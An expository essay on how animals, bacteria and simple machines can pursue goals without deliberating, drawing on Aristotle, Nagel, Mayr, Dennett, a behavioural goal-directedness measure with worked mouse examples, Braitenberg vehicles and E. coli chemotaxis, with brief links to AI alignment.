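# Goals without deliberation in animals and simple agents

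## What it means to have a goal without deliberating

Goal-directed behaviour, in the wide sense, is behaviour that tends to reach a certain end from different starting points and despite disturbances. People show it, and so do salmon, ants and single cells. In people it often involves planning. Someone who wants to run a marathon draws up a training schedule, compares it with others and changes it after an injury. Most living things show no sign of planning, yet biologists still describe bacteria as seeking food and swallows as heading for warmer places. Philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about what such descriptions mean and whether they are literally true. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, are also interested in these cases, because a machine might pursue an end without any written-out plan.

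The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a standard example. In 1966 the biochemist Julius Adler described what these cells do when placed in the middle of a plate of soft agar that contains nutrients. According to a memoir of Adler from the National Academy of Sciences (2025), they eat the food around them, which creates a gradient with little food in the middle and more farther out, and then swim up it. A cell climbs the gradient by alternating between swimming straight and tumbling to a random new heading, and by tumbling less while conditions are improving.

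People naturally say that the bacterium is trying to reach food. This could mean only that the cell reliably ends up near food, wherever it starts. It could mean that something inside the cell represents food and guides its swimming, or that this way of swimming spread because it helped the cell's ancestors eat better. Taken literally, it could also mean that the cell wants food and has chosen to swim to get it, but hardly anyone believes that of a bacterium.

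Even the claim that a bacterium is after food is open to question. Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo write in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010) that for decades afterwards most biologists held that the cell responds to the way a chemical excites its sensors, regardless of whether the chemical benefits it. Later evidence complicates this view. Glycerol was one of Adler's examples of a food that does not attract *E. coli*, but another group saw the bacterium move towards it at similar concentrations. In a different species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops the attraction to that chemical only. So "it is after food" is one description among several, and it may fit some species or chemicals better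 than others.

### Goals, deliberation and awareness

When people talk about trying, they often don't distinguish between having a goal, deliberating about it and being aware of it. Deliberating means, roughly, comparing possible actions before taking one. Being aware of a goal means experiencing aiming at it, as when a thirsty person feels thirst and knows what the glass of water is for.

Having a goal does not require comparing alternatives or being aware of the goal, and either of those can occur without the other. The human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent, an example that *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. This process has a goal in the wide sense, but nobody deliberates about it or feels it happening. A satellite navigation device compares routes, though few people would credit it with awareness. A thirsty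 person who picks up the only glass on the table is aware of a goal but need not have considered any alternative.

An organism can represent a goal internally without being aware of it. Cognitive scientists commonly attribute "sub-personal" representations to organisms and their subsystems. These are inner states that carry information about the body or the world without the whole creature being conscious of them. Okasha treats conscious representation as a special case of this broader kind. Whether a bacterium or a spider has a goal is therefore a separate question from whether it has any experience.

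### Aristotle on spiders, ants and swallows

The distinction between purpose and deliberation is old. In his *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle asks whether nature acts for the sake of ends. He first presents the argument that it does not. On this view, rain falls because vapour cools and turns to water, not to make the corn grow. Teeth may likewise grow sharp in front and broad at the back by necessity, and the animals whose parts happened to fit together survived while the rest perished.

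Aristotle argues that teeth grow for an end. They come up in the same arrangement always or nearly always, which coincidences do not do, and he holds that whatever is not coincidence must be for an end. His clearest examples are animals, which make things "neither by art nor after inquiry or deliberation". For that reason, people in his day disputed whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by some other faculty. Either way, he holds, the swallow builds its nest and the spider its web for an end. He says the same of plants, which send their roots down for nourishment.

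In Book II, chapter 8 of the Physics, Aristotle writes that it is absurd to suppose that there is no purpose because "we do not observe the agent deliberating". His reason is that art does not deliberate. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. He seems to mean that a practised craftsman does not reason out each step afresh, although every step serves the finished ship, so steps can be ordered towards an end without reasoning.

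Aristotle's remark rules out inferring that something has no purpose just because we don't see it deliberate, but it gives no test for when a purpose is present. His other argument, that regular and useful results must be for an end, is weaker now because natural selection explains why teeth regularly suit their work without anything having aimed at that result. The philosopher Empedocles had proposed a similar idea, which Aristotle knew and rejected.

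### Three kinds of goal talk in biology

Modern biologists attribute goals in at least three contexts, which Okasha distinguishes by the debates they come from.

One sense of having a goal comes from a mid-twentieth-century debate about the apparent purposiveness of living things. Biologists wanted a respectable way to say that organisms do things for ends without suggesting that evolution follows a plan, and in 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" to meet that need. In this *behavioural* sense, a process has a goal if it reliably reaches an endpoint despite perturbations. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's examples included the salmon's return to its home stream, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and the movement of a bacterium towards more oxygen. Because such processes don't require a mind, the class is very mixed. Okasha doubts that it forms a natural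 kind, since understanding how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help a biologist understand how a salmon finds its stream.

Students of animal cognition use a more demanding, *representational* sense. They ask whether an animal acts as it does because it mentally represents a goal and has something like beliefs and desires. A rat finding its way out of an intricate maze is a plausible candidate, since it appears to need memory, learning and inference. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that beliefs require language, which rules out all nonhuman animals, while the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas insists that plants are literally intelligent. Most positions lie between these two. Carolyn Ristau, for example, studied piping plovers, which feign a broken wing when a predator comes near their young. The display is so sensitive to the predator's position and movement that Ristau thinks the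 best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away.

Psychologists of learning use a narrower term, *goal-directed action*, for action that depends on what the animal knows about the action's results and how much it currently values them. One test is to make a reward unattractive and check whether the animal keeps working for it.

Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce, or to maximise its fitness, with finding food and attracting mates as intermediate goals. For example, a biologist may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha denies that the bees literally want this, because their nervous systems are too simple and their behaviour is too rigid. "Want" here is shorthand for the behaviour's function, the effect for which natural selection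 favoured it.

The three senses of having a goal are connected. Participants in the older debate usually treated action from a mental representation as a special case of behaviour with a reliable endpoint. The evolutionary usage borrows words such as "wanting", "knowing" and "trying" from psychology and applies them in an as-if sense. "The bacterium is trying to reach food" is fair in the behavioural sense, with the reservation about what counts as food, and reasonable as evolutionary shorthand, but it is doubtful at best as a report of the bacterium's mental representations.

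Insects flying towards light show how easily different senses of "goal-directed" can be confused. Mayr and Nagel would have classed this movement as goal-directed, but in the debate over animal minds it is a stock example of a hardwired instinct, contrasted with the goal-directed behaviour of a rat in a maze. The two classifications are compatible because they answer different questions.

Flying insects near lamps mostly do not head for the light, which complicates the example. In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) filmed insects of ten orders around lamps in the field and used motion capture to track moths and dragonflies in an enclosure. The insects turned their backs to the lamp and flew mostly at right angles to its direction. Under an open sky, keeping its back towards the brightest region holds an insect upright. Beside a lamp, the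 same response makes it circle, stall or flip over and crash. It took three-dimensional flight data to show that "reaching the light" seems to be the wrong goal to attribute to these insects, even in the behavioural sense.

### Explicit goals, implicit goals and policies

An *explicit goal* is a goal held in an identifiable internal state that the system uses to select actions. The temperature set on a thermostat is a very simple example. The device compares it with the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off without deliberating. *Goal-Directedness*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a more elaborate version in which the agent represents a desired state of the world, compares it with its representation of the current state, and plans how to get from the current state to the desired one.

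Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, set out a view common in both cognitive science and computer science, that goals are representations that control behaviour and combine with other goals and with knowledge. For example, a runner who is training for the Boston Marathon and also wants to avoid injury will lengthen practice runs gradually. If the runner then learns that stretching prevents injuries, stretching becomes part of the routine. They contrast goals with desires, which may have no effect on behaviour, and with habits, which may not be rational.

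An *implicit goal* is an end that behaviour reliably serves although no separate internal state represents it. An agent can have such a goal by following a *policy*, which is a written or learned rule that maps its situation to its action. One example is "Keep swimming while the concentration rises; otherwise tumble." This policy doesn't mention food or a destination, but a cell that follows it tends to end up where the attractant is plentiful. The Alignment Forum entry gives simple reinforcement-learning agents as a likely artificial case. These are programs that learn from rewards which action to take in which situation.

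Researchers use "goal" and "implicit goal" in different ways. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses "implicit goals" for objects that look like goals but are useless for the task, such as a key in a grid world that has no locked door. Those who follow Abel and Ho in treating goals as representations may prefer to say that a bacterium has a policy but no goal. Part of the disagreement over simple organisms is therefore about words, and the rest is a factual question about what is inside the organism and how that affects its behaviour.

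A *motivational state* is an internal condition, such as hunger, that changes which stimuli matter and which actions are likely. A hungry animal may turn towards a smell it would ignore after a meal, and it needs no plan to do so. Bacteria may have something faintly similar. Egbert and colleagues report that *A. brasilense* stops moving towards any of the attractants studied when another chemical it can metabolise is present.

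A *deliberative goal hierarchy* is a structure of final goals, subgoals and steps that the agent represents and reasons over. The grid-world study includes a small example of nested goals. In one version, a locked door blocks the way to the target, so fetching the key becomes a subgoal. A person solving the puzzle would normally represent the key as a way to open the door, and the door as on the way to the target. But goals can be nested without the agent representing how they are related. When an evolutionary biologist writes that finding food serves a honeybee's survival and survival serves reproduction, the hierarchy is in the biologist's account, and the bee need not represent any of it.

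### The claim about animals and machines

Many animals and simpler organisms are said to pursue goals without deliberating. They reliably reach certain ends by varied routes, but they do not compare possible actions beforehand or reason over a hierarchy of goals.

One claim is that artificial systems may also pursue goals without an explicit, deliberated hierarchy of them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further. It proposes that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and calls for methods that model goal-directed behaviour as emerging from interaction with the environment, with no explicit goal representation inside the agent.

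The claim about animals and the claim about AI systems need different evidence. Experiments on living creatures bear on the first, though the answer may depend on what "goal" means. AI systems come from programming and training, so a bacterium or a spider can at most be a precedent for them. In both cases, researchers must first establish that a system has a goal and what that goal is, often from its behavior alone.

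## Reading a goal from behaviour alone

A person watching a salmon swim upstream can see only the fish's movements. For much of the twentieth century, some scientists and philosophers thought that movements were enough to identify a goal. They held that a goal is a pattern in behaviour, and that anything showing the pattern has a goal, whether it is a fish or a torpedo. This would make goals fairly easy to study, because nobody would need to look inside a creature or decide whether it has a mind, but the pattern has been hard to define.

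### Purpose as negative feedback

One influential answer came from military research during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a target.

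In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) looked only at what acts on an object and what it does in return, ignoring its internal structure. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as reaching another object. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its orderly movement is not directed towards a final condition.

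The torpedo works by *negative feedback*. Its remaining distance from the goal, the error, controls its next movement, and that movement reduces the error. Suppose that a machine corrects by k times its error at each step, which leaves an error of 1 − k times the old one. With k = 0.5, the error halves every time. With k = 2.5, the machine overshoots so far that each error is one and a half times the last, in the opposite direction, and it swings more and more widely around its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same failure in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely until the water spills.

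Some purposeful acts are too fast for feedback to guide them. A snake strikes at a frog so quickly that nothing it sees after the strike begins can alter the movement. Other acts depend on prediction. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever attracts it.

The snake's strike is awkward for this account. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they counted the strike as purposeful without it. Perhaps they meant that signals from the frog must guide the snake at some point, if only while it takes aim. Even then, the strike itself would count as purposeful because it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, a phrase they admitted was vague, and not because of feedback.

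### Persistence, plasticity and a marble in a bowl

Later writers tried to describe the pattern in a way that relied less on the observer's judgment. In 1950, the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff wanted an account that would cover people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems. Ernest Nagel built on Sommerhoff's work and named two marks of a goal-directed system. *Plasticity* means that the system can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points. *Persistence* means that it adjusts, within limits, to anything that would otherwise keep it from the goal.

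Nagel's main example was how the body keeps its blood at about 90 per cent water. When a mammal drinks, its kidneys remove water from the blood faster. When it sweats, its kidneys remove water more slowly and its muscles release more water into the blood.

A marble in a bowl has both marks too. It ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and if someone knocks it away, it rolls back. Nagel did not think the marble had a goal. If it did, so would almost everything that settles into an equilibrium, and the term "goal-directed" would distinguish very little. He therefore added a third condition, *orthogonality*, which requires the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others.

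When a small marble is pushed a short distance x from the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, gravity pulls it back with a force of about mgx/R, where m is the marble's mass and g is the strength of gravity, so the displacement determines the force. No such law determines how fast the kidneys remove water given what the blood contains. It takes a working body to match the rate to the blood's contents.

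In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau rejected several versions of the condition. One version requires two independent forces that restore the system, but a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and response must come from the way the system is built, and not just from laws of nature. His example was the Watt governor, whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so cut the supply of steam. If the governor is unhooked, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replied that disturbance and response are likewise independent for the marble once the bowl is smashed. This seems right, because the R in the formula describes the bowl and isn't set by any law of nature.

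The 1943 classification handles the marble better, because it requires the object to supply its own energy, and the marble rolls back on the energy of the push. But a candle flame burns its own wax and regains its shape after a draught, and few people would say that it is trying to keep that shape. The right answer is probably that the flame receives no signal about its shape, but telling a signal from any other physical influence requires looking at how the thing works inside, which the behavioural approach had set aside.

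Bedau thinks the marble's behaviour lacks value. A steady level of water in the blood is good for a mammal, while the marble's coming to rest need not be good for anything. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's rolling would have a purpose, although it would roll exactly as before. If this is correct, describing the motion alone cannot settle whether there is a goal. One problem for the proposal is that people pursue plenty of goals that do nobody any good.

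### Missing goals and too many goals

A salmon may set off for the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up. It seems to have the same goal as any other homing salmon, but it never arrives and gets no signals from the stream. Okasha uses this case against attempts to define goals by feedback alone. A defender can appeal to what the fish would have done if the stream had been there. This helps, but the fish might also have entered a different stream that smelled the same, so the defender still has to say which of these imagined cases reveals the goal.

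Faulty systems cause a similar problem. Suppose a disease makes an animal's body hold the water content of its blood steady at 85 per cent. By the tests of persistence and plasticity, 85 per cent is now the body's goal, but a vet would say the body is failing to reach its goal.

Behaviour often fits several goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be seeking the cheese, the corner where it lies, the smell or a full stomach. Moving the cheese to another corner would rule out one of these goals, and an artificial smell might rule out another, but an experimenter can test only the possibilities someone has thought of. Okasha concludes that a process's actual behaviour falls far short of determining its goal, and that it is better to appeal directly to what is inside the process.

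Human behaviour gives another reason to doubt that persistence and plasticity are the marks of a goal. A person may take up the piano, miss two lessons and quit. The behaviour is neither persistent nor plastic, yet the person had the goal of learning to play. Okasha suggests that theorists count such behaviour as goal-directed because a conscious representation of the goal produced it, not because it resembles the regulation of body temperature.

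### Mayr's inner programme

In *The Idea of Teleology*, Ernst Mayr (1992) located the goal inside the organism. He held that natural laws automatically bring a river to the sea and a falling stone to the ground, and that these have end points, not goals. In his account, a goal-directed process gets its direction from a *programme*, which is coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it towards a goal.

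The programme physically exists before the process starts, so the animal's behaviour doesn't need a future cause. This also solves the problem of the dried-up stream, since the salmon carries its goal with it. Some programmes are closed, with all the instructions in the DNA, and Mayr thought that most insect instincts were of this kind. Others are open to experience. A gosling, for example, inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns after hatching whom to follow. Mayr accepted that feedback makes such processes more precise, but he thought the essential feature was a mechanism that starts them.

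Nagel objected that nobody can see the programme, so people must call a process goal-directed on some other basis. Okasha answers that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. The answer is fair, but Mayr himself wrote that biologists infer the programme from the organism's behaviour. Without independent evidence of a programme, the word comes close to being a name for whatever inside the animal produces the behaviour.

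Nagel also pointed to the knee jerk, which seems as programmed as any other behaviour but has no obvious goal. Mayr accepted that some reflexes are goal-directed, such as the blink that protects the eye, but dismissed the knee jerk as an irrelevant property of certain nerves. That excludes the knee jerk because it is useless rather than because it lacks a programme.

Genetics raises the more serious difficulty. Gene activity depends on triggers and conditions in the environment, so Okasha regards the genetic programme as a metaphor at best. He would replace it with an inner representation of the goal, which works like the temperature set on a thermostat. Some animal behaviour depends on such a representation. It is less clear that a tadpole's development does, because something in its genes would have to represent the adult frog.

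Okasha concludes that goal-directed processes form a natural kind only if they share an internal mechanism. A natural kind is a class whose members belong together whatever people think of them. The most promising candidate for the shared mechanism is a representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour. This standard would probably exclude many simple cases, including bacteria whose goals are only implicit.

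### In the animal or in the description

An observer can describe any system physically, which works well for planets. For animals, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it usually more helpful to take what he called the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as having beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs. On this view, such descriptions are justified to the extent that they help with prediction, and it is a mistake to ask whether the animal's behaviour really stems from something like beliefs and desires.

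An observer can test a description of an animal's goal against its behaviour. Suppose someone says a dog wants to bury its bone. This description is far simpler than an account of every cell in the dog's brain, and it predicts what the dog will do in gardens where nobody has watched it. If the dog drops the bone and walks off, the description was wrong. Dennett can therefore say that whether the prediction comes true depends on what the dog does, even though the observer chooses the vocabulary.

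*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalises this idea. It describes a "device" directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by a function that it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate from behaviour alone how likely a system is to be one or the other, and illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid.

Projectivists think that people project goals onto nature. Their best evidence is that a goal can appear or disappear depending only on where an observer draws the boundary of a system. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, discusses a thought experiment from physics in which a demon guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Someone who watches the gas alone will see it gather on the left from any starting arrangement, and could say that it wants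 to shrink. Someone who includes the demon and its memory in the system finds no such tendency, because the memory still holds the details of the starting arrangement.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about beliefs. It proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer imposes this interpretation from outside, and it may be trivial.

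Projectivists can also explain why people see goals so readily. Okasha cites psychological studies suggesting that from a young age people see intention and purpose where there is none. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the production of immune cells may have nothing in common except that all three strike people as purposeful. Successfully predicting behaviour by assuming a goal does not refute projectivism, since a shortcut can be useful to creatures with limited brains without revealing how the thing works. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise distinguishes predicting behaviour with the intentional stance from discovering causal mechanisms.

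Bedau objects that if goals depended on human interest, undiscovered organisms would have none, and caring about a marble would give it one. A projectivist can reply that an undiscovered organism has a goal if it would strike us as having one. The marble is a harder case for the projectivist, because people can find it natural to say that the marble "wants" to reach the bottom and still deny that it really wants to.

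Dennett seems right about single cases. The dog will dig somewhere else if it hits a root, and that is a fact about the dog, not its owner. Samengo accepts something close to this, since attributing purpose to the gas would lead to poor predictions if the demon worked only some of the time. The projectivists have the stronger case on the general category. The word "goal" is useful for dogs, tadpoles and torpedoes, but that is no reason to think biologists will find the same thing in all three.

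The question now arises for machines too. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the intentional stance is increasingly useful for describing and predicting AI agents, but a mathematical account would need precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers can use for measurement.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Roughly, it measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming the system has a particular goal.

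The observer first writes down a possible goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The next step is to work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, so that clumsy agents count too. For each average utility that the system could attain, the observer takes the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything else about the system. The observer then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the actual choices and compares it with blind guessing:

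score = average of [log p(choice | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here p is the probability that the best model policy gives to the choice, and n is the number of options. For several decisions, the observer adds up the scores.

For a single decision, the model policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random. As β grows it chooses the best action more reliably, and when β is negative it tends to avoid the goal.

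A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, left or right with equal probability. It can tell which end has the cheese and goes there 90 per cent of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model policy also goes to the cheese with probability 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. With logarithms to base 2, the average log probability under this policy is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.47. Guessing at random between the two ends gives −1. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.53 bits, which equals 1 minus the entropy of a 90/10 choice. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores 0, because the supposed goal does not help to predict its behaviour.

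| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80 per cent case and report 0.19, because they use natural logarithms.

A mouse that steadily avoids the cheese scores as high as one that steadily seeks it, which makes sense because neither behaviour is more accidental than the other. A researcher who wants to tell them apart can make the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance. The scores also depend on the size of the task. A single decision between two options can score at most 1 bit, and more options or decisions raise that limit, so 0.53 bits in one task may not mean the same as 0.53 bits in another.

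When the goal is unknown, the observer can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues scored a simulated agent for both known and unknown goals on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. Both scores fell as they made the agent's moves more random. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, giving the agent the best possible policy each time. The score for the known goal fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted those in particular.

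They also proved that if an action can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the later outcome. So an agent directed towards something next week must also appear directed towards something tomorrow. In such cases, we cannot tell from the score that the nearer state is only a means to the later one.

We also cannot tell from the score how the agent makes its choices. One mouse might have a fixed reflex that turns it towards the stronger smell, while another pictures both ends of the corridor, compares them and picks the one with the cheese. If each goes wrong one time in ten, both score 0.53 bits, because the formula uses only how often each action follows each situation. Watching them for another year in the same corridor would not tell us which mouse is which.

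*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes two small simulated creatures that performed equally well with different wiring. Their task was to catch blocks of one size and avoid blocks of another. After 60,000 generations of mutation and selection, 13 of 50 populations had produced creatures that did this perfectly. In one of these creatures, signals passed only forwards from sensors to motors. In another, the inner elements also fed back to each other. With at most eight elements each, neither was a planner. Albantakis argues that goals can be meaningful for a system itself only if its parts constrain one another, as in the creature with feedback. This argument relies on integrated information theory, which is controversial, but the wiring differs whether or not the theory is true.

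A change in the surroundings might reveal a difference between the two mice. If a sheet of glass blocks the way to the cheese, the first mouse may press against the glass by reflex while the second looks for a way round. MacDermott and colleagues note that their score describes behaviour only under the observed conditions, and suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. They also think that examining a system's internal workings could have advantages, although in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more practical for neural networks.

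### Is there an objective measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their arguments are better than others.

One objection uses a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does will get it any cheese, so every strategy is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. In a variant, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, and they treat a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that there is no goal. Zero seems right for a mouse that wanders at random. The objection is stronger if the mouse searches every corner for cheese that is not there, because it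 still scores zero for getting cheese, just as the salmon would for reaching its dried-up stream.

Their argument from *granularity* is stronger. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or to own it and eat it later. Any goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, and the same behaviour may fit both versions. Experiments can settle some of these questions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour. The proof requires an observer who sees everything and can freely design new environments, and an agent that maximises its utility perfectly and keeps the same goal in each new environment. Real animals hardly meet those conditions, and the same paper expresses doubt that language model agents do. In practice,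 an experimenter can identify a goal only as precisely as the tests allow, but most measurements have a similar limit.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. What each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goal-directedness hard to compute, but does not make it subjective. An observer who already knows how the second mouse behaves can treat it as part of the first one's surroundings and calculate the score as before. Rajcic and Søgaard warn against taking a failure to measure something as evidence that it is absent.

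Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks sorted points and did not act on anything, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the program may have been unsuited to the job. They also cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, so that the mice did not need to represent the goal itself. That finding counts against looking for one particular kind of inner state, but not against looking inside in general, since that is how the researchers found the cells.

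They conclude that a score reveals only a relation between a system and the model someone uses to describe it. This is correct, and MacDermott and colleagues accept much of it. Their score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers, and if the observer counts the agent's own actions as outcomes, every agent that acts predictably gets the highest possible score. But a relation can be objective. A car's speed is objective even though it depends on what one measures it against. Similarly, two researchers who choose the same outcomes and the same environment will calculate the same score for the mouse. They cannot calculate how goal-directed the mouse is in general, only how goal-directed it is towards particular outcomes in a particular environment.

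## Steering by feedback in bacteria, ants and spiders

A mouse with a reflex and a mouse that pictures the whole corridor can get the same score for seeking cheese. Researchers need to know how each one steers to tell them apart. They know a good deal about how some simpler systems steer, and these systems differ mainly in how much information they store. An imaginary vehicle with two wheels stores none. A bacterium keeps a record of the last few seconds, a desert ant tracks the way home, and a jumping spider can remember what kind of prey it saw before it set off.

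### Vehicles that store nothing

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back. A wire connects each sensor to one wheel, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that wheel turns.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor gives a signal of 3 and the right sensor a signal of 2. If each wire runs to the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers left, toward the lamp. Once it faces the lamp, both signals are equal and it drives straight ahead, faster and faster.

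Braitenberg also considered wires that slow the wheels down, which reverses the effect of crossing them. He deliberately gave the four vehicles psychological names.

| Wires | Effect of light on the wheels | Behaviour near a lamp | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed | Speeds them up | Turns away | Fear |
| Crossed | Speeds them up | Turns towards it and accelerates | Aggression |
| Uncrossed | Slows them down | Turns towards it and slows | Love |
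| Crossed | Slows them down | Turns away and accelerates as it leaves | Exploration |

The vehicle that "loves" the lamp shows persistence and plasticity. It reaches the lamp from many starting points, and if someone knocks it off course, the two signals become unequal and it turns back. But nothing inside it stands for the lamp or for being near the lamp. The signals indicate only how much light is falling on each side at that moment, and the vehicle, unlike a thermostat, has no stored target to compare them with. Reaching the lamp is at most an implicit goal that results from how the vehicle is wired.

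Switching off the lamp would show that the vehicle doesn't store the lamp's position. With no light to slow its wheels, it would drive off at full speed in whatever direction it was facing, whereas a vehicle that had stored the position could carry on towards the lamp in the dark.

### Bacteria that remember a few seconds

*E. coli* can't steer like the vehicle, because it has no way to turn towards anything. Each cell has six to eight rotating filaments, called flagella. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, when the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a run. When they turn clockwise, they fly apart and the cell tumbles on the spot. An average run lasts about a second and an average tumble a tenth of a second. Berg (1988) reproduces the path of a cell that made 26 runs and tumbles in about 30 seconds in a uniform liquid.

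To find food, the cell compares the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. Macnab and Koshland (1972) tested this in a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, by suddenly changing the concentration of an attractant everywhere at once. When it rose, the cells tumbled less, and when it fell, they tumbled more. They could not have been responding to a difference in concentration between their two ends, because the concentration was the same at both.

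The comparison depends on a fast chemical process and a slow one. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that activates a signalling protein, and this protein makes the cell tumble by turning its flagella clockwise. When an attractant binds to the receptors, the enzyme quickly becomes less active, so the cell tumbles less. Other enzymes then gradually bring the activity back to its usual level by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors. If the concentration falls, the cell removes tags. Because these adjustments are slow, the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier.

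Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back this record goes by exposing tethered cells to brief changes in concentration. The cells gave the concentration over the past second a positive weight and that over the three seconds before it a negative weight, and responded to the difference. Mutants that could neither add nor remove tags still responded to the concentration over the past second but did not compare it with the earlier concentration.

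A small difference in run length is enough to move the cell towards food. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and each tumble is equally likely to send it up or down the gradient. Its runs last on average 1.2 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down. One average run in each direction, with a 0.1-second tumble after each, takes 2.4 seconds and moves the cell 24 − 20 = 4 micrometres up the gradient. The cell therefore drifts up at about 1.7 micrometres per second, or 100 micrometres a minute. In three dimensions the drift would be slower, since most runs are at an angle to the gradient.

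This drift could easily be missed in a single cell watched for a minute. Cells that swim at random spread out with a diffusion constant D of about 500 square micrometres per second, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. Their typical spread along a line after time t is √(2Dt), which is about 245 micrometres after a minute, more than twice the drift. After an hour, the cell would have drifted 6 millimetres, while the spread would be only about 1.9 millimetres.

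The cell also needs very little information. It would need about 1 bit per run to know before every tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling, but *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) calculates that a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb a gradient at about 6 per cent of swimming speed.

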